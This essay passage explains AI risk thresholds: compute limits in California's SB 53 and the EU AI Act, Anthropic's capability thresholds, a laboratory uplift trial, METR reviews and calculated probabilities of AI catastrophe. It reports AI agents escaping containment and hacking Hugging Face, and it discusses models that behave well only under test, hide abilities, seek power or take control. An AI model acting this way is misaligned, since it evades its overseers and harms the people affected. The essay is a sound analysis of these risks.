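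Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and replaced the cost condition with the revenue test. Its supporters, in an analysis from the California Legislature, noted that companies above the threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. This spending is a good reason to think they can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't show that their models are dangerous.

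The EU threshold of 10^25 operations also fits the models of its time. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model above it, in March 2023, and very few others had passed it when EU negotiators agreed on the Act that December. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the EU threshold was just below the largest models of 2023, while the US threshold was above them.

Nobody seems to have derived either threshold from an account of how a model becomes dangerous. SB 53 lists dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but it doesn't connect any of them to 10^26 operations. The thresholds are closer to a fit to a handful of models from one year than to a derivation from theory.

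The legal compute thresholds were not calculated from theory, so the vacuum energy miss, which shows how badly such a calculation can go wrong, is only weak evidence against them. A threshold can still be set at the wrong level if it leaves out dangerous models or covers too many harmless ones.

### Why legislators count operations

The calculation that developers make before training is simple. For most language models, training compute is approximately

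C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when training corrects it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the European line and below the American one.

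SB 53 directs the Department of Technology, in its annual review of the law, to favor definitions that let developers tell as early as possible whether they are covered, that are simple to apply, and that give results outsiders can verify. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well. Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue threshold doesn't separate a company's most powerful model from its weakest.

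Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small firms. Models with more training compute are more capable on average, but there are large exceptions. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of language models from 2021 to 2023. The oldest, Gopher, matched the other two on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in the published methods obviously explains why. This is only one test and an informal source, but the roughly tenfold difference is as large as the one between the two legal thresholds.

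### What loosens the tie

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by about a factor of three a year according to the estimates in the previous section. Other changes also affect how much ability a developer can get without crossing a legal threshold.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a small one with 3 × 10^25. The small model may be able to do much of what the large one can, but it is below California's threshold. The statute counts the computing used for a model's original training and any later modifications. It doesn't mention the computing used to train a separate model whose outputs served as training data.

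Reinforcement learning has had a similar effect, even though California counts it. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of the later training. At the old ratio, a developer could do ten times as much of it and add only 9% to total compute. OpenAI concentrated on later training for GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected total compute to rise again with GPT-6, so the link between compute and ability may weaken only temporarily.

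Neither threshold counts the computation used to run a model after training, so neither reflects how long a user lets it work on a problem. The same model may fail to solve a problem in a few seconds but solve it if given hours.

### How long a fixed line keeps its meaning

Suppose a legislature is worried about an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train, and sets its threshold at that number. If the compute needed then falls by a factor of three each year, the same ability takes 10^26 / 3^t operations after t years.

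| Years after the line is set | Operations needed for the original ability | A new 10^26 run is worth, in the original year's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^28 |

At a threefold reduction per year, the requirement falls by a factor of ten every 1/log10(3) = 2.1 years. At 16-fold per year, the lower of MIRI's figures, the same fall would take ten months.

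Assuming the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that would have taken 10^26 operations when Biden signed the executive order took about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the equivalent figure fell to about 4 × 10^23 in the three years after December 2023, which isn't far above the 10^23 at which the Commission begins to call a model general-purpose. To keep covering the abilities it had in mind in 2023, the EU would have to lower its threshold until it covered a large part of the market.

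But if the legislature wanted to cover only the largest models, whatever they can do, the threshold has to rise. The compute developers use for training grew about 3.6-fold a year up to about 2025. If that growth continued, a threshold set at 10^26 in October 2023 would have to be about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026 to stay in the same place relative to the largest runs. One number could serve both purposes three years earlier, but they would now require numbers more than three orders of magnitude apart.

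The right purpose depends on the danger. Usable help with making a pathogen is about as dangerous whether one model or every model can give it. But skill at finding flaws in software probably becomes less dangerous once defenders have had the same skill for a year and fixed the flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies this second idea by calling a general-purpose model "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. That definition never goes out of date, but a developer can't apply it before training.

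### The dispute of late 2026

Anthropic has changed its view of the right threshold. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might not be covered. In 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed 10^25 for a federal law. The rules would apply only to companies that meet this threshold and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish the findings and hire independent evaluators, and the government could block a dangerous release.

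A draft bill leaked that autumn. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it translated the company's proposals into legislative language, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected on 17 October. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

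Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the law would also apply to developers of much weaker systems, because leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, about 100 times the proposed threshold. He argued that this would give large companies an advantage, since they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

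Sam McCandlish has said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 therefore doesn't class them as frontier models, although some of them advanced the frontier. The law doesn't require a short public report for these models, and Anthropic would be free to decide whether to report an incident involving one.

Sacks and McCandlish can both be right about the numbers because they judge the threshold by different standards. Sacks considers 10^25 operations low compared with the largest training runs, while McCandlish considers 10^26 too high given what models can do. But if some leading models take 10^27 operations to train and others take less than 10^26, training compute near the frontier varies by more than a factor of ten, and using much less compute than the largest run is a poor reason to exempt a model.

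The objection about small firms has some merit against a compute threshold of 10^25 alone. At the chip speed and price used above, such a run costs about $14 million, which many startups could pay. The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's published proposal, because a startup that spends $14 million on training is far below the proposal's thresholds of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue tests spare them compliance costs. A fixed dollar amount will also cover more companies as the industry grows, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually", but legislators could index the amount without raising the compute threshold.

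### Keeping compute as a first filter

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for using compute as a first filter, and their case doesn't require the threshold to be exactly right. A filter can be quite inaccurate and still be useful if it is cheap and can be applied early, and if the developer of a wrongly flagged model only has to run some tests and write a report.

Critics of the executive order and the AI Act were already questioning that year whether the number of operations measures risk at all. Nobody had shown that models become more dangerous at any particular amount of compute. A threshold fixed in law would also go out of date as methods improved, and it would give regulators little reason to look at smaller models.

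After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their answer was close to Heim and Koessler's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepted compute as an "initial filter" (quoted in the news story *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*) but advised against relying on it alone. It recommended that regulators also consider early assessments of a model's risks and its effects once people use it.

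Events since then have supported the critics' objection to the specific threshold. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. These events don't refute the case for a filter, since a lower threshold would have covered many of the models that the higher one missed. For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is usually a worse mistake than including a safe one, so 10^25 with a company test seems better than 10^26. That combination would still miss a dangerous model from a small company. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) itself includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

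Some failures of these laws have little to do with where the compute threshold is set. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and most of these require a death or an injury. A hack that hurts nobody can fall outside these definitions regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

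California has also made its threshold hard to change. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation. An early version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over which developers the law covers, but legislators removed it. The Department of Technology now makes recommendations every year, and any change requires a new law.

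*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. The state may end up relying less on compute. In November 2026 it recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The Department's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027. If the Legislature took two years to act on them, and the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, that requirement would by then have fallen by a factor of nine, which is almost the full gap between the American and European thresholds.

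## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have set themselves capability thresholds, which they check by testing their models rather than by counting operations, as legislators do. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). To set a threshold, a company has to work out how much capability is too much.

### From a feared attack to a test

A developer starts with a threat scenario, an account of who might cause harm and how. Suppose a small group wants to make a biological weapon. The developer divides the attack into steps and asks where the group would get stuck today. Some steps may need only money or public information, while others need skills that take years to learn. A model adds the most danger if it helps with a step that would otherwise stop the group. The developer then looks for a test of whether the model gives that kind of help.

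Each stage can go wrong. The scenario may leave out an easier route, as the designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction. Attackers may get stuck somewhere the developer didn't expect, or the test may be much easier than the step it represents.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a model's ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They warned that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may not have access to the model and society may improve its defences.

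Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes CB-1 abilities as "relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons" and CB-2 abilities as "relating to the synthesis of novel weapons".

Version 3.3 of the policy changed the definition of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Replacing a leading specialist sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts, so a model could plausibly meet the old definition and not the new one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

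Koessler and colleagues argue for setting limits in advance partly because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. A threshold protects less against this incentive if the company can reword it, even if the new wording is clearer and easier to test.

Crossing CB-1 doesn't prevent a release. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, for example, with extra biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply to use Mythos, which has looser ones.

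Once a model is above a threshold, safety depends on whether the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the full report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) that the company didn't notice at the time. After finding it, Anthropic raised its rating of the past risk from non-novel weapons, though only to "low". A more accurate test of the model's abilities wouldn't have revealed the gap.

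### Turning a risk limit into a limit on ability

Koessler and colleagues describe a more quantitative method. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the ways an ability could lead to harm. Finally, it finds the level of ability at which the estimated harm would exceed the limit.

In an invented example, the expected number of extra deaths each year is the product of four factors, and the best guess for each factor could be ten times too high or too low.

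| Factor | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt an attack each year | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| Extra chance, because of the model, that a group gets past the step where it was stuck | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Chance that the group then completes the attack | 10% | 1% to 100% |
| Deaths if it succeeds | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 10 deaths a year. If the four errors are independent, the product is typically off by √4 = 2 orders of magnitude, for a range of 0.1 to 1,000 deaths. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is off by four orders, for a range of 0.001 to 100,000.

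If the company accepts at most one extra death a year, and the first, third and fourth factors multiply to 1,000, the model may raise a group's chance of getting past the difficult step by at most 0.1 percentage points. This limit is the capability threshold. Because those three factors are uncertain, the threshold is uncertain by √3 ≈ 1.7 orders of magnitude either way, from about 0.002 to 5 percentage points. If the three errors all point the same way, it could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 100 percentage points, a range so wide that the company learns almost nothing from the calculation.

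A threshold of 0.1 percentage points would also be very hard to test. If 5% of people can complete the step without a model, a trial would need roughly 750,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.1%.

Relying mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advise, doesn't remove this uncertainty, because any error in a risk estimate used to set a threshold also affects the threshold. The company makes the estimate earlier, when it may be less tempted to choose a convenient answer, but it has no more data then.

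They also suggest asking a different assessor about each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total towards a desired result. This might also make the errors more independent, but not by much if every assessor shares the same mistaken belief, for example about how much practical skill an attacker needs.

People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries that found acceptable yearly probabilities of an accident killing 1,000 people ranging from 10^-6 to 10^-11. This spread of five orders of magnitude reflects different values and circumstances, so better estimates of harm wouldn't remove it.

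The right limit also depends on how many scenarios it covers. US rocket launches once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. If an AI company divided one danger into ten scenarios and applied the original limit to each, it could accept ten times as much risk without appearing to relax its standards.

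### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can measure some of the help a model gives. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use language models, including the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

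The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, and the staff set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be without them.

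The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The trial found no significant difference, but that is weak evidence that the models gave no help.

Before the results were in, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both, by factors of about 2 and 5 respectively. But their predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't rule out their estimate of the models' relative effect.

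Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% without them, and those with models finished about six days sooner. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because success rates were low, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

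Computer-based tests had suggested a larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without models and more than 17% with them. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Unlike answering questions, laboratory work requires steady hands and the ability to recognise healthy cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because practical skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

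So a developer who relied on computer tests would probably have overestimated how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory. The trial doesn't show how much late-2026 models would help them. The 2025 models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them.

The trial provides even less evidence about experts, who can reject a model's bad advice and ask a better question, whereas novices often can't tell when the model is wrong. The trial therefore has some bearing on CB-1 but very little on CB-2, which is about replacing world-leading specialists.

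A real attack would also be harder than the trial, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

In the invented example, the company could accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points. If the three core tasks were the step where attackers got stuck, the upper end of the trial's interval would be a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, over 100 times the acceptable increase. Eight weeks of laboratory work couldn't have shown whether the models were below that threshold. Even a perfect measurement of this factor would reduce the typical error in the expected number of deaths only from 2 orders of magnitude to 1.7, because the other three factors would still be guesses.

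### The decisions on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

In September 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities. It relied on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limited how well Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

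Comparing a model with its predecessor is reasonable when the difference is small and the earlier judgement was sound. But several small improvements can together cross a threshold even if none looks important on its own, and a mistake about one model can carry over to the next.

Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams, some of them experts, wrote reports with the model's help. The two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements, were presumably safe substitutes for weapons. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

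The feasibility scores gave much less reason for concern, because no report had scored more than 3 out of 10. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it often misjudged which technical details mattered and how new an idea was.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants to know what result would have put it above. Without an answer, outsiders can't easily tell whether a score was reassuring or merely lower than whatever Anthropic would have found alarming. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden large improvement in advance.

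That doubt is reasonable because, if an attack needs several abilities at once, poor judgement can keep the danger low however good the model is at everything else. Better literature searches would make little difference until someone found a way around the poor judgement, for example by bringing in an expert or adding another tool. The danger could then rise quickly, even though most of the individual scores had been rising slowly for months. A test can give some warning if it includes attempts to work around the model's known weaknesses, but the testers may not think of the method that eventually works.

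### When the estimate is close to the threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its decision on Opus 5.5, it said its internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that outside tests were consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) had tested the model over 10 working days, but noted that this work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

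METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate as a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3, and disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold.

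If the threshold is a doubling, an estimate of 1.9 is 0.02 orders of magnitude below it. An error that small would not have changed a decision about whether an aircraft could carry a uranium bomb, but it could change a decision about whether the threshold has been reached. If the true value could be as high as 3, the estimate can't show whether it is above or below 2.

Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

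Anthropic has also lost some of its own evidence. By August, its best research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored so near the maximum that the tests could no longer show much improvement. A low score on a hard test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a near-perfect score gives little idea of how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

### METR's review of misalignment risk

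A model can also cause harm without an attacker's help if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It also makes claims about how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent harm if a model is misaligned.

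Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained the models, and direct tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and each line of evidence starts from even odds. If the four are independent, together they reduce the probability to about 3%. If they all depend on the same assumption, the probability could stay close to 20%. For example, a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them could make several of these lines of evidence misleading at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the possibility of sudden changes in a model's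 abilities or behaviour as models get larger.

Anthropic had raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk from models as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence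 suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their criticism of the evidence is therefore more useful than their agreement with the rating, which relied on much of the same evidence.

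Their reason for agreeing also weakens as models improve. If the risk is low mainly because a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model needs a new assessment, even if its training and safeguards are the same. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 came out after July. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is still low.

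## Calculated probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words such as "low". Others have calculated the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes power from it. They usually split the catastrophe into steps, estimate a probability for each step and multiply them. Max Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI. The constant is named after the physicist to whom Pearl Buck attributed a limit of three in a million.

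The arithmetic is easy, but the estimates range from 0.01% to 77% because people choose different steps and rely almost entirely on judgement to decide how likely each one is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra used, published the best-known calculation in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that can make and carry out plans in the real world. He divides the argument into premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

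| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

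The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Raising both 40% figures to 57% is enough to double the product, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell 40% from 57% here.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report and regrouped the argument into three premises with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, more than ten times Carlsmith's estimate. Soares thought the long chain was misleading because it makes it look as though many things have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when many things have to go right for humanity to survive. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* makes a similar complaint. Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe might happen, but the review favors asking how the world could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. It suggests that Carlsmith's framing makes everyone's estimates too low.

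A long chain tends to give a low answer. Someone who won't put any step above 80% can't get more than 26% from six steps, or 11% from ten. But a short chain can give too high an answer, because it is easy to give a broad premise 95% without noticing everything it assumes.

### When one fact affects every step

Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and all three depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI. If control is hard, each has a 90% chance of going wrong. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely would put each step at 50%, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

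½ × 0.9^3 + ½ × 0.1^3 = 0.365

or 36.5%, almost three times as high.

Multiplication still works if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. After one failure, control is probably hard, so the probability of the second failure rises from 50% to 82%. After two failures, the probability of the third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5% again.

Carlsmith's premises have this form, so the method is sound. But the people who estimate the probabilities have to make these adjustments in their heads, and few would move from 50% to 89% without doing the calculation. The adjustment can also be downward, because an early AI accident might frighten governments into acting, which would make the next failure less likely.

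### Froolow's 1.6%

The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by a health economist known as Froolow, reached a much lower figure. Froolow wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted to test its own views. The Fund put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15%, assuming somebody builds it, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make the Fund change direction.

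Froolow asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a similar six-step chain. Their average answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to about 19%. Individual answers varied a great deal, which the averages don't show, so Froolow used the method that Sandberg and colleagues had applied to alien civilisations. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times.

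About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. One low answer is enough to make a product small, and a high answer can't offset it. Replacing a 60% step with 10% divides the product by six, while replacing it with 100% multiplies it by only 1.7. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%.

However, the ordinary average of the 5,000 products was about 9.6%. When a computer draws the answers independently, multiplying the ordinary averages for each step gives about the same figure, however widely the answers vary, so uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower it. Froolow's other two figures use the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. Using it on each step before multiplying raised the result to 19%, while using it on the 5,000 products, many of them close to zero,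 lowered the result to 1.6%.

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% has odds of 1 and 1% has odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of odds for three probabilities is the cube root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability. The table shows how much the choice matters if the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 50%.

| Average | Result | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
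| Mean | 17% | Deciding now, without finding out which value is right |
| Median | 1% | Saying what level the risk is as likely to be above as below |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | Pooling forecasters who have all judged the same event |

A reader of Froolow's essay used a bet to show the problem with the geometric mean of odds. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a 9% chance, so anyone who used it would expect to lose $11 and would wrongly turn the bet down.

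Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on forecasting, reports that the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median in two large comparisons of ways to pool forecasts. But Sevilla recommends the ordinary mean for combining models that can't all be right. A funder deciding what to spend on AI safety is combining such models, so the appropriate figure from Froolow's simulation is 9.6%. This is less than an order of magnitude above the headline figure, but it is above the Fund's 3%, while the headline figure is below it.

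Even 9.6% may understate what these people believed. Drawing the answer for each step from a different person mixes optimists with pessimists and removes any correlation between the steps. When another reader raised this, Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers instead. The mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds to 2.3%. Some of that correlation may come from temperament rather than knowledge, but mixing the answers removes it whatever its source.

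Froolow's practical advice still holds despite these objections. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is worth finding out which, because the two cases call for very different policies. In the survey, one of the most informative questions was whether people could stop an AI that had begun to take power.

### Four layers of defence

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the calculation round and ask what would save humanity. They describe four layers of protection:

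1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. Each layer's probability of failure is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four probabilities. The table shows the result for several imaginary people.

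| Who | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to avoid estimating the risk at 5% or more. If you give the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us, you need more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work when the plateaus fail to keep the total risk below 5%. The researchers think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable because every layer faces serious difficulties. Oversight, for example, would have to keep working for thousands of years while AI grew more powerful.

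The result covers a long period, which makes it hard to compare with Carlsmith's, which stops at 2070. Destruction here also includes a drastic, lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

In his January 2025 reply, *What are the odds?*, Marco Grossi objects that the moderate optimist's case gives oversight a 50% chance after alignment has failed. He argues that people would probably use AI to watch other AI, which works only if the watching AI is aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods depend on alignment, oversight's chance of working falls to 25%, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi then adds a ban on powerful AI as a third kind of oversight. The ban has also failed by that point, so the risk rises to 10.4%.

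Grossi is right that the layers depend on one another, but the new figures aren't much better than the old one. The original formula already uses the chance that oversight works after the other layers have failed, so anyone who puts that chance at 50% should have taken the dependence into account. Grossi gets 9.4% or 10.4% by treating each kind of oversight as equally likely to be the one that works, so the result depends on how many kinds one lists.

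The same problem affects the number of layers. If we add a fifth layer for unknown ways of surviving and give it a 50% chance of working, the risk halves to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate ways, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that no fixed number or range makes sense, because nobody can say how much to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of.

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests using the incompleteness of these lists as a check. A list of ways to survive will probably miss some, so it gives an upper bound on the risk, and a list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound for the same reason. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one calculation is wrong. Carlsmith's later figure and the moderate optimist's fail this test, because the first is more than 10% by 2070 and the second is only 6.25% over thousands of years.

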